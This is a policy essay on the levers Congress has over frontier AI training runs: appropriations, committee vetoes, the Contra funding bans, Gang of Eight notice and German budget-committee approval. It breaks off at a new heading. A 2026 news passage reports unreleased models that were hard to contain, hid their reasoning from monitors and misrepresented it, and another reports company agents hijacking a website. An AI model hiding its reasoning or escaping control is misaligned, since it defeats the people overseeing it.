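Congress already has an approval rule for public money. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation, a law that permits the government to spend money for a stated purpose. An agency therefore can't spend money unless Congress acts. *Chadha* left this power intact because an appropriation passes both houses and goes to the President. Committees have also used the power to regain, through bargaining, a veto over many executive decisions. However, most frontier training runs don't depend on public money.

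### Limits, bans and permission to move money

A spending law sets an amount, a purpose and usually an expiry date. An official who commits more than the law provides breaks the Anti-Deficiency Act and can face prosecution. *Public Law 119–74* (2026), which funds the Commerce Department and several other agencies, shows how detailed the instructions can be. It gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about $1.25 billion for research and services, reserves $405 million of that for projects listed in a separate table, and allows at most $5,000 for official receptions.

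Congress can also forbid an agency to use its money for a particular purpose. Such a ban, called a rider, might stop the Energy Department from spending anything on a training run above 10²⁶ operations. Riders are harder for a President to resist than joint resolutions of disapproval, because vetoing a spending law to get rid of one rider can shut down a whole department. But a rider normally lasts only as long as the money it governs, often a year, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

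Agencies can't predict a year's costs exactly, so Congress lets them move some money around. Moving money within an account is called reprogramming. Moving it between accounts is called a transfer and requires permission in a statute. In return, committees expect notice and often a chance to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) describes the Pentagon's procedure. For the more important changes, the department waits for a letter from each committee concerned, which may include the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees. It then follows the lowest amount approved.

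One committee can therefore hold back money that all the others would release. In a June report on transport and housing spending, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) gave a similar instruction. If the House and Senate committees answer a request differently, the agency has to reconcile the answers, and if it can't, it should treat the request as unapproved.

### Why agencies obey vetoes that courts would not enforce

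*Chadha* prohibits a committee from forbidding an agency to use money it already has, but Congress has kept writing such powers into law. Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, counted more than 200 new legislative vetoes between the decision and October 1992. By 2005 there were more than 400, most of them requiring a committee's approval, and by the end of 2013 nearly 1,000 had been counted. One spending law for 2002 contained twenty committee vetoes.

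The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies (THUD) Appropriations for FY2026* (2026) gives a current example from Public Law 119–75, which became law on 3 February 2026. The law requires both Appropriations Committees to approve certain charges under the heading for a working capital fund, which pays for services that several offices share.

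Presidents regularly sign these laws and announce that they will ignore the vetoes. President George H.W. Bush said in 1991 that he would treat them as having no legal force. Agencies mostly comply with the vetoes anyway. Fisher, then a specialist in the separation of powers at the Congressional Research Service, explains that they have to go back to the same committees for money every year, so a quarrel over principle is harder for them than for a President.

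His main example is NASA. In the early 1980s, Congress capped spending on several NASA programmes but let the agency exceed a cap if the Appropriations Committees agreed. When President Reagan signed the agency's spending bill in July 1984, he objected to seven committee vetoes in it and said he would apply the law consistently with *Chadha*. This implied that agencies would notify the committees and then act as they chose.

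The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both the veto and NASA's permission to exceed the caps. NASA would then need a new law whenever a spacecraft cost more than planned. On 9 August 1984, NASA's head, James Beggs, wrote to the committees to propose a compromise. Congress would move the caps out of the law and into the accompanying report, which is not legally binding, and NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. NASA was still keeping the promise nine years later.

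In 1987 the White House budget director, James Miller, tried the same challenge, objecting to a rule that required the committees' written approval before officials moved foreign aid between accounts. Representative David Obey, who chaired the subcommittee for foreign aid, answered that the administration could then "spend the money like we appropriated it". Miller backed down. He tried again the next year, and Congress deleted both the veto and the power to move the money. In 1989 the two sides settled on a law that required fifteen days' notice and didn't mention approval. An administration that ignored a committee's objection would probably lose the power to move money the following year.

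The courts have accepted such arrangements. In *City of Alexandria v. United States* (1984), an agency selling surplus government land had deferred to a committee's objection. A lower court called this a forbidden veto, but a federal appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that an agency may choose to listen to a committee.

The NASA bargain worked because the agency wanted flexibility and the committee could take it away without losing anything itself. An AI regulator would also want flexibility. For example, it might want to move money from salaries to computing time mid-year when a company submitted a model that was unusually expensive to test. The Appropriations Committees could make their approval depend on how the regulator handled permits. But the regulator could still issue a disputed permit and manage without the flexibility.

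### The rule for federal buildings

In 1955 President Eisenhower's Attorney General advised that committees could not control how the executive used money that Congress had already appropriated. Congress increasingly avoided this objection by applying the committee veto to its own spending process, a form of approval that has had a stronger legal basis.

The best-known example is a 1959 rule on federal buildings, now section 3307 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code. Congress may appropriate money for a building project or lease above $1.5 million, a threshold officials can adjust for construction costs, only if the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure have both approved its purpose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, first sends the committees a prospectus giving the location, the maximum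 cost, and the reasons existing buildings can't meet the need.

Congress tightened the rule in January 2025. If a project grows or shrinks by more than 10 per cent, the GSA now has to get a new approval. Approvals given since then also lapse after five years if the agency has not signed a lease or started the project. In an emergency declared by the President, the GSA can lease space without a prospectus for up to 180 days.

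Lawyers have disagreed about whom the rule binds. In 2014 both committees approved a new Transportation Security Administration headquarters of up to 625,000 square feet. The GSA awarded a lease for a larger building, and a losing bidder sued. In November 2015 the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the committees' resolutions set binding conditions on the money. No appropriation covered the larger building, so the lease was void. Wifcon's *Whether GSA Violated 40 U.S.C. § 3307* excerpts the ruling.

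The GSA obeyed the judgment without appealing, but asked the Justice Department whether it had to follow the court's reasoning in future. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Committee Resolutions Under 40 U.S.C. § 3307(a)* (2018) concluded that it did not. The opinion's reasoning was that the rule covers when appropriations "may be made", and only Congress makes them, so the GSA may spend money that Congress appropriates without the committees' approval. William Rehnquist had reached the same conclusion about a similar law in 1969, as a Justice Department lawyer.

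The Office of Legal Counsel added that the court's reading would make the rule unconstitutional, because two committees would dictate how an agency used its funds. It also pointed out that the committees don't always approve the same terms. For the security headquarters, only the House committee had limited the space per employee, and only the Senate committee had added an energy efficiency requirement.

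The Justice Department's reading is stronger because it fits the words of the rule, and the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, agrees with it. But that reading leaves the committees with a fairly weak veto. A member can object on the floor to money for an unapproved project, but nobody has to, and a simple majority can usually waive the objection. Congress also funds most leases in a lump sum, which was about $5.6 billion in the 2016 spending law. According to the GSA, Congress regularly funds projects that have not met the rule.

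### A government-owned AI cluster

Congress could do the same for computing by barring appropriations for any large federal AI cluster until the House Science Committee and the Senate Energy Committee approved a prospectus. The prospectus would give the number of chips, the cost, the largest planned training run and the safety tests. Judging by its opinion on buildings, the Justice Department would accept this as an internal rule of Congress.

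The rule would control construction much better than use. Once the government owned the chips, a new training run would need only electricity and staff, which the agency could probably pay for from its general budget. A statute that aimed to control the runs themselves would need a second clause, which might look like this:

1. Congress may not appropriate money for a federal AI cluster above a stated size until both committees have approved its prospectus.
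2. No agency may use federal money for a training run above 10²⁶ operations unless a spending law names the run and sets its maximum size.

The second clause would bind the agency, because only another law could permit the run. It would also give the Appropriations Committees a lawful way to refuse. They write the first draft of each spending bill, and a run they left out would stay unfunded unless the rest of Congress added it. Approval would be slow, because Congress passes most of these bills once a year and often late.

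As a shortcut, Congress could forbid spending on any training run "not approved by" the two committees. Spending laws have included similar clauses for building projects. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks Congress may adopt approvals the committees have already given, because both houses and the President can see what they are enacting, but may not give legal force to whatever the committees decide later.

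Under the existing buildings rule, the GSA may not lease space for computer operations at an average rent above the threshold unless it sends the two committees a written explanation of why no public building will do. This provision does not require their consent. The Energy Department, which owns most of the government's largest computers, generally builds its laboratories under other laws.

Private money could also weaken a rule for government clusters. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, as a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. If a partner pays for the chips and gets part of the computing time in return, a limit on federal spending may not cover the partner's training runs. To cover them, Congress would have to attach the limit to the use of the site as well as to the money.

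### Contracts, regulators and private runs

Congress funds AI through several accounts, and the sums it controls most directly are small compared with the industry's. The 2026 spending law provides $235 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips. NIST's $1.25 billion pays for all its research, including the AI testing body CAISI, for which the law's paragraph on NIST sets no separate amount. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By comparison, private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years.

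Congress could bar agencies from buying AI services from any company that trained a model without permission. That would matter to a company that wanted defence work, but a large developer has many other customers. A company that expected its next model to earn tens of billions of dollars would probably train it even if that meant losing a $200 million government contract.

Funding gives Congress firmer control over a regulator, even one that charges companies for its work. For example, the Patent and Trademark Office's fees were expected to cover its whole budget of nearly $5 billion in 2026, but the office can spend them only with permission from the annual appropriations law. If it collects more, it must send the Appropriations Committees a spending plan, which the law treats as a reprogramming. An AI regulator funded by permit fees could operate under the same terms. If Congress instead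 let it keep and spend its fees permanently, the committees would lose most of their influence over it.

| Target | What Congress can do through money | How a training run could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Government cluster | Refuse to build it, or ban large runs on it | A private partner pays for the run |
| Company that sells to the government | Bar agencies from buying its services | The company gives up the sales |
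| AI regulator | Cut its budget or attach conditions | The law does not require a permit, or the regulator has already issued one |
| Run paid for by investors | Nothing directly | The company needs no appropriation |

Congress has some indirect influence over the last group. A company may want federal land for a data centre, a government loan or a permit for a power line, and a rider could stop officials from spending time on its application. But a company with its own site and power supply would not need to apply.

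### The Contras and the limits of a funding ban

Congress's best-known attempt to stop a secret programme by cutting off its money came in the 1980s. The CIA was arming the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In December 1982 Congress forbade the CIA and the Defense Department to spend money for the purpose of overthrowing that government. The Reagan administration said its purpose was to stop Nicaragua from sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador, and the aid continued.

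A year later, Congress capped the aid at $24 million. In October 1984, after learning that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours, it passed a far broader ban, which barred any agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly. The bans are called the Boland Amendments after Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. Boland also chaired the subcommittee that oversaw NASA's budget, and had received Beggs's letter two months before the 1984 ban.

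The staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy office, found other money for the Contras. Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North ran much of the operation. Saudi Arabia gave about $32 million, and Taiwan and private American donors gave smaller amounts. The United States was also secretly selling missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. North and his partners charged Iran more than the weapons cost, and congressional investigators later traced at least $3.8 million of the profit to the Contras.

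The administration's defenders argued that the National Security Council was not an intelligence agency and that the ban covered only money appropriated by Congress. Most of the investigators rejected both arguments and said the profits from selling government weapons belonged to the Treasury. No court decided whether the operation had broken the Boland Amendments.

Congress could not enforce the ban because it did not know about the operation. In 1985 the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, assured members in writing that his staff were obeying the law. In January 1986 President Reagan approved the arms sales to Iran in a written order that also told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Members found out in November, when a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. By then they had voted to resume military aid to the Contras.

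The Boland Amendments cut off the CIA's budget for the Contra war, and the Contras had to rely on foreign governments and donors. But the ban covered only certain agencies and funds, and White House staff claimed that neither they nor the money they used was covered. A ban on training runs by the Energy and Defense Departments could fail in the same way. White House officials might ask a friendly company, or an allied government with its own chips, to train the model and share it. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the ban to every federal employee, forbid officials to ask outsiders to do what the officials themselves legally could not, and require reports on any model the government received without paying for it.

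In 1989, three years after the scandal broke, congressional committees also gained an unusually explicit veto over aid to the Contras. Secretary of State James Baker accepted the veto because he had no other way to get $50 million in humanitarian aid for them. He promised in a letter that the aid would stop after 30 November unless party leaders and the relevant committees told him it could continue. The White House counsel objected, and the former judge Robert Bork called the deal "even more objectionable" than the veto in *Chadha*. Four members of Congress sued, but a court dismissed the case.

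### When the President refuses to spend

Baker's deal worked because he wanted to spend. Congress has much less leverage when the President wants to withhold money, a practice called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who asks Congress to cancel funds can withhold them for 45 days while it considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the President must release the money.

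On 28 August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Much of the money would expire when the fiscal year ended 33 days later, so he could withhold it until then without a vote in Congress, a manoeuvre called a pocket rescission. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* sets out the dispute over whether this is legal. The White House budget office argues that the Impoundment Control Act allows 45 days of withholding and does not expressly forbid a request late in the year. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency headed by the Comptroller General, replies that the President must release the money before it expires, even if the 45 days are not up, because expired money cannot be released. It concluded in 2018 that nothing in the Act lets a President shorten the life of an appropriation.

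The audit office's reading makes more sense of the Act, since the other one would let a President cancel almost any expiring money by waiting until August. Judge Amir Ali ruled on 3 September that the administration had to spend the money by the end of the month, and an appeals court refused to suspend his order, according to States United's *Sharing the Facts About Last-Minute Funding Cuts*. But on 26 September, four days before the fiscal year ended, the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion, with three justices dissenting (Gerstein and Cheney, 2025, *Supreme Court blesses Trump bid to withhold $4B in appropriated foreign aid*). The majority took the preliminary view that the Act probably barred the plaintiff groups from suing, but stressed that this was not a final ruling, CBS News reported.

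Congress tried to protect its choices in the 2026 spending laws by making detailed spending tables legally binding for some accounts, including one for economic development grants. These tables are normally only guidance. A spokesperson for the budget office told the *New York Times* that none of the executive's powers to control spending had been "compromised", according to AlterNet's *Republicans in Congress quietly voted for backdoor effort to tie Trump's hands*.

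Congress can therefore keep a government AI training run from starting by refusing to fund it, but it cannot rely on funding to keep inspectors at work, because a President who disliked AI testing could withhold their budget late in the year. AI companies would then have a reason to press for the money's release only if the law banned untested training runs.

NIST's research money for 2026 has no expiry date, so a President could delay it but could not make it lapse by waiting. At the export control bureau, only $94 million of the $235 million has no expiry date. The other $141 million was available only until 30 September.

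## Secret notice to eight congressional leaders

US law requires the President to tell a few members of Congress about secret operations abroad. The requirement is meant to stop Presidents from hiding such operations from Congress, as the Reagan administration hid its help for the Contras. It is the closest existing model for telling legislators about a frontier training run that a company or the government wants to keep quiet. However, the members who receive the notice cannot forbid the operation.

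### From the finding to the notice

A covert action is an operation meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. Intelligence gathering is not covert action. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the President to first issue a finding, a written determination that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation and state whether outsiders will help pay for it or carry it out. In an emergency the President can decide first, but officials must record the decision at once and put it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve an operation that has already happened, and no agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding.

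The President normally reports the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential, the President can limit the report to the eight members of Congress known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee.

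A President who limits the notice in this way must give written reasons. The other members of the two committees learn that a restricted notice exists and receive a general description of it. Within 180 days the President must either show the finding to both full committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so a President can withhold the finding from the full committees indefinitely.

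The President can also tell nobody in advance. The law then requires the President to report fully to both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* points out that a President who skips the eight leaders apparently has to give the later report to both full committees, not just to the eight.

Congress and the White House have never agreed on what "timely" means. In 1990 President George H.W. Bush vetoed an intelligence bill over reporting rules that Congress had added after Iran-Contra. He was the first President to veto such a bill, according to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, and he signed a nearly identical one in August 1991. The bill's negotiators wrote that "timely" meant within a few days. Bush replied that he expected to report that quickly but would rely on his constitutional powers if he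 waited longer. A President who took the same view of a government training run could let it finish before telling anyone in Congress.

### The failed rescue in Iran

Congress created the eight-person notice in 1980. A 1974 law required the CIA to report its covert operations to as many as eight committees, but allowed it to report after the operations had begun. Senators were working on a bill that would reduce the number of committees to two but require the CIA to report in advance. That April, during the negotiations, US forces tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. President Carter had not told the intelligence committees about it because he feared disclosure.

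Senator Birch Bayh, the Indiana Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, was furious. He suggested that Presidents could in future tell five or seven members, so that at least somebody in Congress would know. On 6 May, twelve days after the rescue attempt, his committee adopted an amendment from Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii that named the eight leaders. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) explains that the limited notice would preserve secrecy in rare cases while letting congressional leaders "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". The Carter administration supported the bill.

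The rescue was a good argument for telling very few people, because lives depended on secrecy and it would have been needed for only a few days. But Congress did not limit the procedure to short operations.

### Howard Baker's condition

The 1980 law also said that the committees did not have to approve an operation before it began. Senator Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, had asked for this condition in 1976, when the Senate was setting up its intelligence committee. The resolution creating the committee called on agencies to inform it of significant activities in advance, and Baker wanted to make it "absolutely clear" that this meant consultation and not consent.

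His condition is still in force, in the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*. The Senate Intelligence Committee applied the same principle to the eight leaders, writing that notice to them "in no way suggests prior approval".

Years before *Chadha*, Congress had vetoes over arms sales and national emergencies. It could have tried to claim one over covert action too, but chose to accept only notice.

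### What the eight can do with a warning

A leader who dislikes an operation can object to the President. Peter Hoekstra, a Michigan Republican who was one of the eight for several years, rejected the idea that members were powerless and said he had once gotten a policy changed by complaining to President George W. Bush. In 1980 the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, testified that the committees' reviews had influenced how the agency carried out covert actions, and that this was "absolutely" beneficial. Turner was then asking Congress to cut the number of committees he reported to, so he had a reason to praise the two that would remain.

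A better-documented case comes from Panama, although it involved a full committee. In 1988 President Reagan signed a finding that authorised the CIA to help remove the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, by force if necessary. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw it. The administration kept the finding but promised to warn Noriega if it learned that the groups it was working with planned to assassinate him. About a year later the next President, George H.W. Bush, told the committee that the promise no longer applied. When a coup against Noriega failed in October 1989, Bush's national security adviser went on television and partly blamed the committee. The committee had won a concession without a veto, but the administration could withdraw it and still hold the committee partly responsible for the failed coup.

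The eight can also try to cut off funding. The CIA generally pays for the start of a covert action from its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund that Congress refills each year. The agency must notify the relevant committees before using the reserve but does not need their approval. If the eight opposed an operation, they could urge the intelligence committees not to refill the fund, but they would first have to tell those committees about the operation. Congress can also deny money for a specific activity, which bars the intelligence agencies from spending other funds on it.

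All of this works slowly, so it suits an operation that lasts years better than one that lasts weeks. It would have little effect on a training run that ended before the next budget.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to monitor some international communications of people in the United States without a warrant. Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became the senior minority member of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003. On 17 July he attended a classified briefing on the programme and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day.

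Rockefeller's letter to Cheney raised "profound oversight issues" (Media Matters, 2006). Rockefeller reminded Cheney that he himself was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and wrote that the security rules prevented him from consulting staff or counsel on his own. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities" (OODA Loop, *Democrats Say They Never OK’d Wiretapping*). He put a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices.

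The reporter James Risen found no evidence that Cheney ever replied, according to an extract from Risen's book on the website of EFF, a digital rights group. The programme continued, and the public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in December 2005. Rockefeller then released his letter (UPI, 2005). Senator Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, responded that he had heard no objection from Rockefeller in nearly three years. Rockefeller answered that he had made his concerns known from the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Defends Domestic Spying*. The letter shows that Rockefeller did object, but privately and to Cheney, so Roberts may not have known.

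It is also hard to establish afterwards what members agreed to in a secret meeting. In March 2004, when the Justice Department doubted that part of the surveillance was legal, the White House called in the eight leaders. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, testified in 2007 that they had agreed the surveillance should continue. Several of the Democrats disputed his account.

The 2003 briefing did not fall under the covert action law, because the programme gathered intelligence. The executive generally briefs only the four leaders of the intelligence committees on such programmes, an informal practice described in the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. No statute provides for this practice, so the President did not have to give written reasons for limiting the briefing or reconsider the limit after a set time.

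Members faced much the same limits on using the information in both kinds of briefing. Representative Jane Harman, a California Democrat who attended restricted briefings, complained in 2006 that members could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the issues with other members of the committee. Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat who later chaired the House committee, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings during the Bush administration. The Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute stops the leaders from sharing such information with their committees. It seems the executive set the conditions and the leaders accepted them.

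### The attempt to take the decision from the President

Supporters of the eight-person notice argue that it protects dangerous operations while still involving Congress, and that leaders who object can go straight to the President or use the spending process. Critics reply that the leaders cannot examine a programme properly without help, and that Presidents have restricted notice to the eight too often. The legislators who drafted the covert action law wrote in 1991 that the restricted notice was for operations of extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life. But a congressional inquiry into the September 2001 attacks suggested that most notices about covert action against Osama bin Laden went only to the eight leaders.

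Supporters of secret notice have a strong case for operations like the Tehran rescue. For a programme that lasts several years, the risk of a leak has to be weighed against the risk of going years without any independent lawyer or engineer in Congress examining the programme.

In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to delete the eight-person notice from the law. Each intelligence committee would have written its own procedures for restricted notices, so Congress would have decided how many members to tell. On 8 July the Obama administration objected strongly and warned that the President's advisers would recommend a veto. The Senate committee kept the existing procedure but tightened it, and the House gave way. The 2010 law added the 180-day review, the general description for other committee members and the requirement that the President give reasons in writing. The President still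 chose who would be told, even though the same party controlled the House and the White House.

People outside a small group cannot judge how well the procedure works. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service listed basic facts about the procedure's record that remained unclear, including whether Presidents had always explained their reasons and whether the eight had ever decided to inform the full committees. The senators who sponsored the 1980 law had intended the eight to make that decision.

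### What legislators heard about AI models in 2026

No similar procedure exists for AI, so in 2026 legislators mostly learned what companies and the White House chose to tell them. In July, OpenAI said its chief executive, Sam Altman, would brief administration officials and lawmakers the following week on the company's next models. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), part of the discussion would be about how the models would affect work. Curi (2026) reports in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that Senator Sanders arranged a bipartisan briefing in September on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI.

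Mike Johnson, one of the eight as Speaker, joined President Trump and AI executives at the White House later that month. He promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). No briefing of the Gang of Eight on an unreleased model appears to have become public, although a classified briefing might have stayed secret.

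The White House was also secretive about its own plans. In August it was working with companies on unpublished safety measures, and lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). It completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that month but had not released it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). Democrats were still asking for answers in October, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

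Senators also had little chance to test the technology themselves. In September, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given misleading accounts of it. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all.

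If companies do keep their best models to themselves, legislators would learn that those models exist under a law that requires notice before training, but not under one that applies only when a company releases a model.

### A notice for a training run

The covert action law applies to what the government does to influence conditions abroad, so it would not cover a company's training run and would not normally cover one at a federal laboratory. Congress would have to write a new law, but it could borrow much of the notice's content.

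| Covert action notice | Possible notice of a training run |
|---|---|
| Foreign policy objective | Abilities the company wants the model to have, with forecasts from smaller test models |
| Agencies and outside parties taking part | Developer, data centre owner, and any government or foreign partner |
| Legal basis, if a committee asks for it | Permit for the run, or the exemption the company is relying on |
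| Significant changes to the operation | A larger run, a new training method, or a model that gets around its restrictions |
| Reasons for telling only eight people | Reasons the full committees cannot see the details yet |

The notice would also need technical information that a finding does not contain. It should state the planned number of operations, the number and location of the chips, the dates of the run, and who can get access to the model. It should include the previous model's worst safety test results and specify which results during training would make the company stop. Because the model's abilities become clear only as training goes on, the company should have to update the notice at set checkpoints.

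The eight leaders could not assess all this alone. They can often judge a covert action by asking political questions, such as whether the country should interfere in another government's affairs and what would happen if the public found out. Notice of a training run would be more like the briefing Rockefeller received, because the run's risks would depend on technical details.

Congress could require that cleared experts read each notice with the eight leaders. The resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee set a precedent by letting the committee decide, in consultation with the CIA's director, which of its staff received security clearances. An AI law could guarantee each party at least one computer scientist and one lawyer, and let them keep notes in a secure room.

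Those experts would need some information that did not come from the company. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. Either group could send its findings to the eight leaders. The Commerce Department's existing testers would be less independent, given the informal reporting to the White House that PBS News described.

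The law must also say who sends the notice. The covert action law gives this duty to the President and the heads of the agencies involved. A President cannot pass on what a company has not disclosed, so an AI law would need to require the developer to report first. The developer could report to the Commerce Department, which would forward the notice to Congress, but an administration that favoured the run might then delay or edit it. It would be safer to make the developer send the same document to the department and to the eight leaders' cleared staff on the same day. For a government run, the head of the agency would have to send the notice.

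Companies would not always be forthcoming. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website but had kept the incident quiet (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). A notice law would need penalties for late or false reports and protection for employees who contacted the eight leaders directly. It would also need confidentiality rules, because training plans are usually trade secrets rather than classified information.

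The covert action law requires only that notice come before the operation begins, which could be an hour before. Cleared experts would need days or weeks to study a training plan, so an AI law should require a waiting period after the notice.

### If the eight had to consent

The eight leaders would have much more power to obtain information if a training run needed their signatures. Rockefeller could only write that he was unable to evaluate the surveillance programme, and the White House could ignore him. If the programme had needed his consent, he could have refused to sign until a lawyer and an engineer had read the file. There would also have been a record of who had agreed.

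If all eight had to sign, one refusal would block the run. If five were enough, blocking it would take four refusals, which either party could supply alone because the eight are always split evenly between the parties.

Consent would also make the leaders responsible for the result. Those who signed would have a reason to defend the run later, even if it went badly. If they refused, they might be attacked as the senators were after the failed coup in Panama, this time perhaps for letting a Chinese company get ahead. Party leaders with little technical knowledge might well decide that signing was safer.

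*Chadha* almost certainly rules out a statute requiring the eight leaders' consent. Repealing Howard Baker's condition would not change that, because the obstacle is now the Constitution.

Congress could come closer by requiring a joint resolution for each run and putting the details in a classified annex, which members would read in a secure room. It already handles intelligence budgets this way. The Speaker and the Senate majority leader, who are among the eight, largely control when their houses vote, so either could usually hold up a resolution. But many more people would know about the run. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich had $18 million for covert action in Iran added to the classified part of an intelligence bill, and the press reported it before President Clinton signed the bill.

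A President could also promise not to approve a training run without the leaders' agreement, much as the Bush administration did in 1989 when it gave party leaders and committees a say over aid to the Contras. The promise would not require a statute and could take effect immediately. But it would depend on the President needing something from Congress in return, and the next President could drop it, as Bush did with the promise about Noriega.

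## Committee and parliamentary vetoes outside the United States

The rule that stops congressional leaders from holding a binding vote comes from *INS v. Chadha*, which interprets the US Constitution. In Germany, a parliamentary committee can stop the government from buying a warship, and the Bundestag, the elected parliament, must consent before the government sends armed troops abroad. The European Parliament can block a change to the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. Britain's Parliament could create similar powers by ordinary law, but its intelligence committee has no such powers.

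### The 25 million euro rule

A German defence contract worth more than €25 million has no legal effect until the Bundestag's Budget Committee approves it. The rule covers purchases, development projects and contracts with companies that operate equipment for the armed forces. The full Bundestag does not vote on the contract, as Jones notes in *German lawmakers approve billions in military expenditure* (2025), and the head of state does not sign it. Congress lost this kind of committee veto in 1983.

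The committee claimed this role in May 1981, after the Tornado combat aircraft went over budget. For four decades the rule was an informal practice, like NASA's promise to the Appropriations Committees. The Bundestag wrote it into law in 2022, when it created a €100 billion special fund for the armed forces. The government's draft covered only contracts paid for by the fund and had no provision for contracts the ministry signed too early. The Budget Committee extended the rule to all large defence contracts and added the clause that suspends them until the committee approves. The Bundestag's research service gives this history in *Verträge mit einem Finanzvolumen von über 25 Millionen Euro* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024).

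The finance ministry sends each proposed contract to the committee, where a few members, called rapporteurs, study it for their colleagues. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 21. und 22. Sitzung*, a committee agenda, lists rapporteurs from all five party groups, so the opposition sees the papers too. The research service argued that the rule's wording and purpose also entitle the committee to a contract's annexes, which may contain the technical specification and the payment schedule. A committee reviewing a training permit would need the same right, because the safety tests would probably be in an annex.

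### How often the committee refuses

The Bundestag's budget committee approves nearly everything that reaches a vote. The defence ministry counted 103 submissions in 2025, worth more than €83.5 billion, and Defence Industry Europe's *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects* reports that 103 were approved. The committee approved 30 of them in one sitting on 17 December. In 2026 it had decided 68 submissions by 4 November, according to *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record kept by the trade publication Großwald. It approved five more a week later, worth just over €2.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt fünf Rüstungsvorhaben im Wert von 2,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

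These totals make the committee look more compliant than it is. A submission that lacks support can drop off the agenda before a vote, and Großwald writes that binding conditions are now the norm.

| 2026 | Purchase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Attack drones from two German start-ups | The committee released €540 million from a €4.4 billion framework and capped purchases at €1 billion |
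| April | Fuel containers, €263 million | The committee paused the order because the unit price had more than doubled since 2021 |
| July | Four frigates, €6.3 billion | The submission came off the agenda over doubts in the coalition; the committee approved it days later with conditions on cost, reporting and delivery |
| November | Anti-tank missiles for helicopters | The submission came off the agenda without a stated reason |

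The cap on the drones was well below what the ministry had wanted, according to DW's *Budget panel approves drone deal for Lithuania brigade* (2026). The Bundestag's budget committee refused to let the ministry buy the fuel containers without competition, then approved them in June after an open tender (Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Four Bundeswehr Procurements*). At one sitting in April, it did not approve two projects (Table.Media's *How the Budget Committee is keeping the Ministry of Defense waiting*, 2026). Nobody seems to publish a refusal rate, and one based only on votes would miss most of these cases.

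### The complaint that it slows rearmament

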